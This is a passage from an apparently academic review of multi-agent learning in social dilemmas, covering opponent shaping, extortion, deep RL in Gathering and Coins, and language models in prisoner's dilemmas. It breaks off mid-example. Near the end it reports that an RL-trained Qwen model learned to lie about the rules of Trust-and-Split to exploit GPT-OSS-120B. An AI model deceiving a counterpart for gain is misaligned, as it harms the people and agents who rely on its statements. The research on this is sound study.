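When Meulemans and colleagues then trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became cooperative. Here each agent followed the naive gradient of its payoff against the other's current strategy. That gradient usually leads to mutual defection, so the different outcome must come from the starting strategies.

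The extortion formula suggests why. At the largest permitted scale φ, an extortioner with factor χ in this game ignores its own last move. It cooperates with probability (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1) after the opponent cooperates, and never after the opponent defects:

| Extortion factor | Degree of reciprocity |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| no limit | approaches 0.50 |

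An extortioner thus reciprocates little more than it must to keep cooperation profitable for the other player. Its degree of reciprocity always stays above the threshold of 1/2. When two extortioners meet, each rewards the other's cooperation, so each gains by cooperating more. Two random strategies would rarely give each other that incentive.

To learn to cooperate, learning-aware agents need to train with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. Those trained only with each other could not escape mutual defection, because they never observed how a naive learner responds to being rewarded. In a mixed group, an agent earns more reward by reciprocating with naive learners and by demanding less from other learning-aware agents. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents in such a group learned to cooperate with each other.

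The mixed group also changes which strategies are equilibria. When two agents always defect, the gradient is zero for every probability except that of cooperating after the agent defected and its opponent cooperated. Raising this probability rewards naive learners for cooperating, so mutual defection is no longer stable. Agents that start from mutual defection first learn to reward naive learners and only later learn to open with cooperation. Strict tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because agents can teach naive learners faster with a slightly different strategy, but the agents that move away from it still cooperate fully with each other.

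### Why looking further ahead made LOLA worse

LOLA contains a version of the same mixture. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner taking a few steps, but starts that learner from the strategy of the actual opponent, which is another LOLA agent. If there are only a few steps, the modeled opponent can still learn but stays close to a strategy that resists extortion.

Meulemans and colleagues tested this by varying the number of steps. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they used few steps but earned little when they used many, such as 20. A new naive learner trained against one of these low-earning agents gave in to unfair cooperation, so the agents were not defecting unconditionally. Both had been trying to extort an opponent that would not yield. Adding the ordinary gradient against the actual opponent improved their payoffs again.

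Forecasting a naive learner's future more accurately made the agents worse at dealing with each other, so LOLA's false assumption looks less like a simple mistake.

Exact gradients are not available in most games, so Meulemans and colleagues also derived a method that learns from sampled play. It must account for naive learners averaging over a batch of games before they update. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, a batch contained 16 games, so a single move had only a small effect on the opponent's next strategy. With this batch size, an earlier method, M-FOS, gives the payoff in the current game 16 times too much weight relative to later games. In a mixed group with the same neural networks, agents that used M-FOS ended up defecting, while agents that used the new method, which corrects this weighting, cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners.

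### Learning within a game

These methods still divide the players into naive learners, which update often, and learning-aware agents, which update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents use a recurrent neural network that takes in the whole history of the current game, so they can change their behaviour during a game without changing their weights, which is known as *in-context learning*. Each agent can act as a naive learner within a game, adapting to its opponent, and as a slow learner between games, when training changes its weights.

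Weis and colleagues used the same payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in games of 100 rounds. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one opponent. They drew that opponent's five probabilities of cooperating uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and kept them fixed. The agent wasn't told which type of opponent it faced and had to infer this from the moves.

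One of the two methods used to train the agents was *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method that compares the payoff after each move with an estimate of the expected payoff.

The other, which they call *predictive policy improvement*, first trains the network to predict the next move, observation and payoff, using 200,000 games between random memory-one players. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate each option's total payoff, Q. It then multiplies the network's predicted probability for each move by e^(0.01Q) and rescales. A 5-point advantage therefore raises an option's odds by about 5%. Over 30 phases, Weis and colleagues repeatedly collected 20,000 new games and retrained the network on all the games so far, so that these small changes built up.

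They ran each method with ten random seeds. Both produced cooperation between learning agents in the mixed setting, but not when Weis and colleagues changed either of two conditions:

| Training opponents | Does the agent know what it faces? | Outcome between learning agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random memory-one players and a learner | no | cooperation |
| Random memory-one players and a learner | yes | defection |
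| Another learner only | only one possibility | defection |

In the middle row, the agent saw a memory-one opponent's probabilities before the first move, or a blank marker if it faced another learner. It no longer had to adapt to an unknown opponent and could use a separate strategy against learners.

The comparison for the predictive method is slightly confounded because Weis and colleagues removed the memory-one players from the initial training data as well as from later games, replacing them with random sequences of moves. The A2C agents had no such initial training and also defected when they trained only with another learner, so the missing opponents still seem to be the main cause of defection.

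### Testing the steps separately

Weis and colleagues then trained agents in stages to see whether extortion really links adaptation to cooperation.

The first agents were trained only against random memory-one players. When these agents then played against particular fixed strategies, they moved towards the best reply within a single game, so training against varied opponents had indeed taught them to adapt.

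Weis and colleagues then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it. With the predictive method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 a round. This was more than its opponent earned, but slightly less than the 1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation, so it isn't exploitation in the sense used here. The A2C extortioner did exploit its A2C opponent, earning about 1.25 a round. The researchers suspect that it had found a more complicated strategy aimed at that opponent's weaknesses.

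Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. With the predictive method, each drew the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defecting.

Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The lack of varied opponents at this stage may also contribute, since meeting such opponents had taught the agents to adapt. If training gradually removes one agent's tendency to adapt, the other agent can no longer influence that agent. The A2C agents that kept meeting memory-one players throughout training did reach cooperation.

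The stages are good evidence that this route can work, but it is harder to show that agents follow it when everything happens at once. Weis and colleagues observed that early in mixed training, learners tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later. Agents could also produce this pattern by waiting to cooperate until they have ruled out an opponent that ignores their moves. Both explanations depend on agents working out what kind of opponent they face, so the test with labels does not distinguish between them.

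### What the variety of opponents contributes

The random players do not teach cooperation by example, because on average they are no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, and defecting is the better reply to many of them. In mixed training, the agents learned to defect heavily against opponents that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

The variety of opponents matters because no single strategy suits all of them. The agent has to infer from its opponent's moves how that opponent responds, which gives the opponent some influence over it. A learner can act like a strict reciprocator, and an agent that has learned to cooperate with strict reciprocators will then cooperate with it. This stops working if a label reveals that the opponent is another learner, which would explain why the same variety of opponents led to defection when the agents knew which kind they faced.

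So adding different opponents may not be enough. An agent that can recognise its training partners from an irrelevant detail, such as a fixed opening sequence, might behave like the agents with labels. The range of opponents probably matters too. If none of them reciprocated, defection would be the best reply to all of them, and the agent would have no reason to adapt.

### Other payoffs and other games

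Weis and colleagues' results come from one payoff table, in which the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost. The first step of the argument requires that a learner gain by giving in to extortion. A constant defector gains this way only if T + S exceeds 2P. This is true of their table, but not of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0. Mutual extortion would probably lead to cooperation less reliably there, though in-context learners may be able to make larger changes in strategy than gradient learners can.

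Chicken should be even harder. The best strategy against a naive learner in chicken is to defect constantly, as Bully does. If two agents had both learned this, each would gain by giving way. If one gave way first, it would stay exploited, as happens to naive learners with a single probability. In assurance, an agent has nothing to extort, and a learning-aware agent would only need to persuade its opponent that it will cooperate. None of these experiments tests chicken or assurance.

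The length of the game may also matter. Every game had exactly 100 rounds, so defecting in the last round always gives an agent a higher payoff. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A larger network that keeps track of the round might learn to defect near the end, and then in earlier rounds too. Meulemans and colleagues' agents already did something like this with naive learners. They encouraged cooperation at first and exploited it towards the end of the sequence of games.

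Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in a richer environment, CleanUp-lite, which is a game on a five-by-four grid. Players collect apples on one side, but apples grow more slowly as a river on the other side fills with dirt. Cleaning the river helps both players but takes up the cleaner's time. Players can also zap each other, which freezes the target for five steps. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods. The naive learners in that group began as copies of the learning-aware agents, because learning from scratch would have taken them too long. These results give some support to the earlier account based on naive and learning-aware agents, but they do not test Weis and colleagues' simpler training method.

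### When only one side is learning-aware

A naive learner can benefit from meeting a learning-aware agent. It averaged −1.54 against LOLA and −1.99 against another naive learner. Against learning-aware agents in CleanUp-lite, naive learners did more of the cleaning but still collected more apples than when they played agents trained with the other methods. The learning-aware agent takes the larger share of a larger total, much as a zero-determinant extortioner does.

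If a learner is free to defect, a zero-determinant extortioner cannot hold it below the mutual-defection payoff P for long, but an agent that keeps changing its behaviour can exploit the delay before the learner adapts. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model trained to influence its opponent's learning averaged 3.96 in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection yields 1, while its naive opponent got 0.1.

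The two-sided result requires that both agents can extort. If one only adapts, the other has no incentive to move from extortion towards cooperation. In Weis and colleagues' second stage, where the adaptive agent was frozen, the new agent had no incentive to become fairer.

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, propose a defence for this case. They treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a game between the people who deploy the agents. A pair of algorithms is a *learning equilibrium* if neither side would gain by deploying a different one. Their algorithm, *learning tit-for-tat*, learns behaviour that maximises a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of the payoffs. It also tests statistically whether the other player's moves fit an algorithm that learns to maximise the same measure, and punishes that player for one episode if they do not.

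In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, two such agents reached the best joint payoffs. One such agent also reached them with an opponent designed to defect whenever it predicted that the test would not detect the defection. Clifton and Riché suggest that this opponent came to expect punishment. Unlike mutual extortion, the method has cooperation built in, and the two sides must agree beforehand on which measure of welfare their agents should maximise.

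## Deep reinforcement learning in the Gathering and Wolfpack games

In most of the games discussed so far, cooperating and defecting are single moves that the experimenter labelled in advance. Overfishing a lake, by contrast, consists of many small actions, none of which is a defection on its own. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues introduced the term *sequential social dilemma* for games of this kind and trained deep Q-learners in two of them.

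### Payoffs for whole policies

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent currently sees. Let π^C be a policy that counts as cooperative and π^D one that counts as defecting, and write V(π, π′) for the total discounted payoff that a player using π can expect against a player using π′. The four payoffs are then

$$R = V(\pi^C,\pi^C), \quad S = V(\pi^C,\pi^D), \quad T = V(\pi^D,\pi^C), \quad P = V(\pi^D,\pi^D).$$

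The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these numbers meet the same conditions as in a two-by-two game. Greed, T − R, is now what a player gains over a whole game by switching from a cooperative policy to a defecting one while the other player keeps cooperating.

Leibo and colleagues classify policies as cooperative or defecting by measuring a behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and setting two cut-offs. Policies between the cut-offs belong to neither group. The payoffs therefore depend on the choice of policies as well as on the rules of the game.

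### Collecting apples and hunting prey

Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 steps. An agent sees the part of the grid around and ahead of it as coloured pixels.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while after two hits. Hitting a rival earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to collect the apples alone. Frequent use of the beam counts as defection.

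In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection. The agents learned to cooperate either by meeting first and chasing the prey together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

The agents were naive learners, each with its own small neural network (two hidden layers of 32 units by default).

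### Estimating the payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues estimate the four payoffs in several steps:

1. They train agents under many settings, varying how fast apples grow back and how long a hit removes a player, or the capture radius and the bonus for hunting together.
2. They take cooperative policies from the settings that produced the most peaceful or most joint behaviour, and defecting policies from the opposite settings.
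3. They draw a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player and play the four possible pairings.
4. They repeat this with new draws until the average return in each cell settles.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, report such averages for Coins, a version of the Coin Game used to test LOLA, where each coin is worth 1 point and taking the other player's costs that player 2. They trained the cooperative policies to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and the defecting policies to maximise the agent's own. The learner's average returns were:

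| | Partner uses cooperative policy | Partner uses defecting policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner uses cooperative policy | 68 (R) | −56 (S) |
| Learner uses defecting policy | 109 (T) | 2 (P) |

R = 68 exceeds both P = 2 and S = −56, and 2R = 136 exceeds T + S = 53. Greed (T − R) is 109 − 68 = 41, and fear (P − S) is 2 − (−56) = 58. Both are positive, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma for these policies.

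The payoffs are consistent with about 68 coins of each colour appearing in a game. Two cooperators then get 68 each. A defector that takes all the coins of its own colour and 41 of its partner's gets 109, while its partner gets 27 and loses 82, for a total of −55. Two defectors that share all the coins equally get 0 each. The greed of 41 is thus the number of coins a trained defector takes from a trained cooperator, so a less skilled defector would have given a smaller T.

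In Gathering, most of the social dilemmas that arose were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressor never gets that time, so P is larger than S. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, depending on the settings.

### What made agents defect

Agents in Gathering used the beam more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents had no reason to attack. In Wolfpack, a larger group bonus and capture radius led to more joint hunting.

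Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher discount factor | more | more |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

Patience, in the form of a higher discount factor, favours defection in these games, whereas it favours cooperation against tit-for-tat. Leibo and colleagues explain the result in Gathering by describing an attack as a kind of investment, because aiming takes time now and the extra apples come later. They do not explain the result in Wolfpack. The agents in Gathering also respond only to what they currently see, so they can do little to punish an earlier attack.

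An agent that stores more experience gets more practice with the other agent's behaviour. "Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" suggests that this practice helps agents in Gathering dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it, and that it helps the wolves in Wolfpack coordinate.

Leibo et al. attribute the opposite effects of network size to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack it has to track and hit a moving target. In Wolfpack, an agent can hunt alone without considering its partner, but to hunt together it has to adjust to where the partner is. The larger network did more of the harder behaviour in each game, attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. The four payoffs don't measure this difficulty, so two games with the same payoff matrix could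 produce different behaviour.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited to two network sizes in two games, and Leibo and colleagues did not separately measure how hard each behaviour is to learn. Payoff order may also contribute. Some Wolfpack settings are stag hunts, where joint hunting is the best reply to a cooperative partner, so a more capable learner might hunt with its partner more often simply because the reward is higher.

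### A deep version of tit-for-tat

Leibo and colleagues studied how learning agents behave without intervention. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead wanted to build a single agent that could cooperate without being exploited. Copying the partner's last move doesn't work in these games, because a single move, such as a step to the left, is neither cooperation nor defection.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, learns two complete policies before it meets its partner. It learns the defecting policy by playing against itself to maximize its own reward, and the cooperative one by playing against itself to maximize the sum of both rewards. In the game Coins, selfish training produced agents that took every coin, while cooperative training produced agents that took only their own colour. In a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 and the other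 player loses 2, the cooperative agents gently hit the ball back and forth.

The agent starts with its cooperative policy. Whenever the partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. Half the simulations start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves is its gain from deviating. The agent adds up these gains and switches to its defecting policy once the total passes a threshold. It defects just long enough for the partner to lose more reward than it gained, then resets the total and cooperates again. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets a partner gain more from deviating before the agent responds.

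Unlike tit-for-tat, the agent returns to cooperation whatever the partner does during the punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich compare this to win-stay, lose-shift, but the length of the punishment is adjustable. They prove that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating if lasting cooperation is worth more to it than lasting defection by at least a certain margin, namely the largest gain from one deviation divided by γ. (The proof assumes exact values and that the defecting policy is the best reply during a punishment.) In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this means

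$$\frac{R-P}{1-\gamma} > \frac{T-R}{\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P},$$

which is the threshold for grim trigger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, a defection gains 2. One round of punishment, as in win-stay, lose-shift, costs only 1.8, but two rounds cost 3.42. The agent can therefore deter defection without punishing for ever.

### Results against cooperators, defectors and learners

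The table shows average returns in Coins. The last column gives how much more a partner earns by always using the cooperative policy than by always using the defecting one.

| Agent | Earns with a cooperator | Earns with a defector | Earns with a copy of itself | Partner's gain from cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | −41 |
| Always defecting | 109 | 2 | 2 | −58 |
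| Switching agent | 69 | −14 | 63 | +33 |
| Grim trigger on actions | 109 | 2 | 2 | −59 |

The switching agent cooperates almost fully with cooperators and with copies of itself. It loses some reward to a defector because it has to detect the defection and keeps offering to cooperate again, but it loses far less than an unconditional cooperator.

The last row shows why the agent judges actions by their value. The version of grim trigger in that row defects forever once its partner takes an action that its own cooperative policy would not have taken. Two cooperative policies can take different routes to the same coin, so it soon mistakes a cooperative partner for a defector. Its results are almost identical to those of constant defection.

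Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one player's strategy in Coins and trained a new selfish learner against it. The learner learned to take every coin when the fixed player always cooperated and, more slowly, when that player always defected. Against the switching agent, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish agents would. The same test failed in Pong, where training was unstable. The switching agent also needs access to its partner's rewards and a copy of the game in which to run its simulations.

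Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, replaced the switch with a continuous degree of cooperation. Their agent mixes the action probabilities of a cooperative and a defecting policy, with a weight that sets how cooperative it is. A recurrent network estimates the partner's weight from its recent behaviour, and the agent sets its own slightly higher. Two such agents that started by defecting in a version of Gathering gradually led each other to cooperate fully. This took longer than in a simpler fruit-collecting game, because the main clue to a partner's cooperativeness in Gathering is how often it fires, and both agents began by firing a lot.

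### What later experiments confirm and change

These experiments from 2017 and 2018 are now history as far as the networks are concerned, but researchers still use the method. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, applied it to nine richer games. They trained agents with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Their defectors learned from their own rewards and their cooperators from a reward shared by all. Average returns in five of the games were:

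| Game | Main reason to defect | Return with own rewards | Return with shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | fear | 39 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest (open map) | fear | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | greed | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | greed | 446 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | fear | 105 | 505 |

Selfish learners still do much worse than learners with a common goal, often because they destroy a shared resource. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing in a patch once someone takes the last one. In Clean Up, as in CleanUp-lite, apples need a clean river to grow, and selfish agents hardly clean it. However, sharing rewards fully is not always best. In Clean Up, agents achieved a return of 1,780 when they exchanged only part of their rewards, probably because each could more easily learn which of its own actions had helped.

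The result for Coins conflicts with Lerer and Peysakhovich's matrix. Guo and colleagues find fear but no greed, meaning that an agent earns more by cooperating if its partner cooperates, whereas the earlier matrix has a greed of 41. Yet a player that otherwise follows the cooperative policy could presumably gain by also taking a coin of the other colour when it is right next to one. The trained defectors in *SocialJax* may have been less efficient at collecting coins. An estimated matrix depends on the policies that were trained, so a better defector might reveal greed.

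Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that selfish learners can also fail to cooperate when there is no dilemma. They confirm that Commons Harvest and Clean Up are social dilemmas, but find that Externality Mushrooms is not. Its five players can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater a reward of 1, or green ones, which give a reward of 2 split equally among all players, or 0.4 each. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A player that eats green mushrooms therefore does better overall, even if it values only its own reward, because it also gains when others eat the new green ones.

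PPO agents that started with five players missed this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Other agents started alone, where eating a green mushroom gives the eater a reward of 2, and then met more players one at a time. They learned to eat the green ones. This supports Leibo and colleagues' broader point that agents may fail to cooperate because cooperation is hard to learn. Here, though, the obstacle is a long delay before the reward, and Willis and colleagues did not vary network size. Leibo also co-wrote this paper and *SocialJax*, so neither is a fully independent check. The result also qualifies the statement in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) that independent deep reinforcement learners fail to cooperate in sequential social dilemmas, since low cooperation alone does not show that the incentives caused it.

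Cooperation also depends on the number of players. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues' agents preserved the apples in groups of two to four but ate them all in groups of five to seven. The player that takes an apple gets its full value, while all players share the loss from slower regrowth, so the incentive to overharvest grows with the size of the group.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the definition to players with unequal payoffs by giving each player its own T, R, P and S. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-6-Luna, for all five players instead of training agents. Its cooperators and defectors differ only in a short passage of instructions about whether to care for the group. Both of the paper's games met the conditions for a sequential social dilemma.

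### A switching agent that sees only its own rewards

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the partner's rewards. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each of its actions, then uses its own value estimates with the roles reversed to estimate what the outcome is worth to the partner. It adds this estimate to its own value to learn a cooperative policy and subtracts it to learn a defecting one. The method works only if the players have similar roles, though their payoffs can differ in size.

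The agent adds up how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than a cooperative partner's would, and defects for a fixed number of steps when the total gets too high. It therefore reacts to its own losses, while Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent reacts to its partner's gains. A clumsy partner that causes harm without profiting could make the newer agent defect, but not the older one.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two PPO learners ended up defecting against each other, for a combined payoff of 2 a round. A PPO learner and the switching agent together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when the agent was still learning both its policies. Without the switch, the PPO learner exploited the cooperative agent, earning 3.7 while the cooperative agent earned 0.7. Switching also led a PPO learner to cooperate fully in a stag hunt.

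The advantage disappeared in CleanUp-lite, where players can freeze each other. Two PPO learners had a combined return of 14. A PPO learner reached 18 with the agent that always cooperated and 16 with the one that switched. With five runs and standard deviations of up to 5, the order of these results is uncertain. But the switching agent tried to freeze its partner about twice as often as the cooperative one. A frozen partner cannot clean the river, so punishment also reduces the supply of apples for the agent that punishes.

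## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

The networks that learned Gathering, Wolfpack and Coins started with random weights. A language model starts with what it has learned from human writing, and developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. It often cooperates when it first plays one of these games. So far, this initial cooperation has not kept language models from learning to defect, as small learners do, when each model learns only from its own payoffs.

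### How language models play before any training in the game

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated surprisingly often in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, while GPT-4 defected permanently after its opponent defected once.

Newer models differ from each other enormously. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models the same written descriptions of 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, mostly ten rounds long, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Affonso also measured how each model responded to its opponent's last move:

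| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

The last column is only a rough estimate of the degree of reciprocity, because the percentages pool many opponents and games and the strongest models played each pairing only once.

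A learning partner's best reply depends on this reciprocity, not on the overall cooperation rate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, a cooperating learner gains 2 by defecting once but loses 3 in the next round if the opponent retaliates. It should therefore keep cooperating only if the opponent's degree of reciprocity exceeds 2/(0.9 × 3), or about 0.74. Claude Opus 4.6 is well above this level, Gemini 3 Pro is right at it and the others are below it.

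The instructions also seem to affect cooperation a lot. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the models played only once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated around 70% of the time in Affonso's tests.

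Repetition explains part of this difference. With an 80% chance of another round, the models in *CoopEval* recovered on average 59% of the gap between the payoffs for universal defection and universal cooperation. But repetition cannot explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time even in the last of Affonso's ten rounds, when nobody could punish defection any more. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in that round.

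The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) gave them choices between their own interests and a counterpart's, which is not a standard two-by-two game. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave up resources for its counterpart, but was much less willing to when the prompt described repeated evaluation, even though cooperating with copies of itself would have been especially useful there. Expecting a longer future therefore does not make every model more cooperative.

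None of these tests changed the models' weights. The experiments that did so used much smaller models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the models in the table.

### Three games with a temptation to take too much

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games, each ten rounds long.

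The first game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models' training data probably included descriptions of this game, so Piche and colleagues left out its name and called the moves A and B.

In *Split No-Comm*, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. The players value at least one kind of item differently, but their three values add up to the same total. Each player asks for some number of each kind. If the two requests for a kind add up to more than ten, the players share those items in proportion to their requests, so two players who both ask for ten hats get five each.

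In *Trust-and-Split*, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message before both request coins. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round. Together they earn the most if they tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes every coin.

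In the splitting games, cooperating means leaving items to the player who values them more, and defecting means asking for everything. The average payoffs per round are:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50.6 | 49.9 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 0.7 | 10.0 |

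R in Split No-Comm follows from the rules, and the other values in the splitting games are averages that Piche and colleagues measured. Players in Trust-and-Split need to write messages, so the researchers had to train the cooperators and defectors, and the values in that row depend on how well those agents learned to play.

All three games have the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, but the temptation is much weaker in the splitting games. The gain from defecting on a cooperator equals R − P in the prisoner's dilemma, about a third of R − P in Split No-Comm, and almost nothing in Trust-and-Split, where the incentive to defect is almost entirely fear (avoiding the loss from cooperating with a defector).

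### What training did to the models

Piche and colleagues used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method common in language-model training. The agents play several copies of a game from the same random starting conditions. If an agent earns more from some point onwards than in the other copies, the update makes the words it wrote at that point more likely. Each agent played against the latest version of itself and learned only from its own payoff, as a naive learner does.

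Rewards ended at the level of greedy play for every model in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and moved directly to greedy play. Agents in Split No-Comm learned to ask for every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

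A more likely cause than the known final round is that the models started out cooperative but not reciprocal enough, like McAvoy and colleagues' gradient learners whose initial strategy was to always cooperate. The known final round does not seem to be the cause, because Piche and colleagues saw no difference when the length of the game was random.

A fairly weak reciprocator would be enough to sustain cooperation in Split No-Comm. Greed and fear are equal there, and by the formula for the cooperation game with benefit b and cost c, a partner's degree of reciprocity needs to exceed only about 0.27. The small models may have been unable to reciprocate even this much. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model exactly how to play tit-for-tat, it roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in either splitting game.

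Self-play did not help the language models as it had helped the Q-learners of Bertrand and colleagues, because two Q-learners always made the same move as each other. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two copies can make different moves. When one copy defects and the other cooperates, the update reinforces defection.

### Exploiting a larger model

The greedy agents also did well against a model that was not learning. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which ran with low reasoning effort. Averaged over three runs, the Qwen agent began to earn more than its opponent after about 50 training steps, and the gap kept widening as GPT-OSS-120B's payoff fell.

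The agent did this partly by lying about the rules. For example, if it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. Piche and colleagues observe that it used its reasoning to do arithmetic instead of checking for deception.

Piche and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as too cooperative, but "gullible" fits at least as well. In a single further run, an agent trained against GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, began to exploit it in the same way after about 150 steps. A low cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore seems to offer little protection against exploitation in a game with messages. The models might have detected the lie with more reasoning, but Piche and colleagues did not test either one at higher effort.

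### Advantage Alignment

As a remedy, Piche and colleagues adapt *Advantage Alignment*, a method Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller networks. Like LOLA, it takes into account that the opponent responds to the agent's behaviour. LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, whereas Advantage Alignment only changes how much credit each action receives.

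An *advantage* is how much better an agent does from a given round onwards than it would on average. Write A¹ₜ for the learner's advantage in round t and A²ₜ for the opponent's. Ordinary training credits the learner's action with A¹ₜ alone. Advantage Alignment credits it with

$$A^1_t \;+\; \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k .$$

The sum is over the learner's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent rounds, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the learner has been doing well, the sum is positive and the term favours actions that help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and the term favours actions that hurt the opponent.

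Suppose that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, as in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, and that defecting now would give the learner an advantage of 1 and the opponent an advantage of −3. The other numbers here are also made up for illustration:

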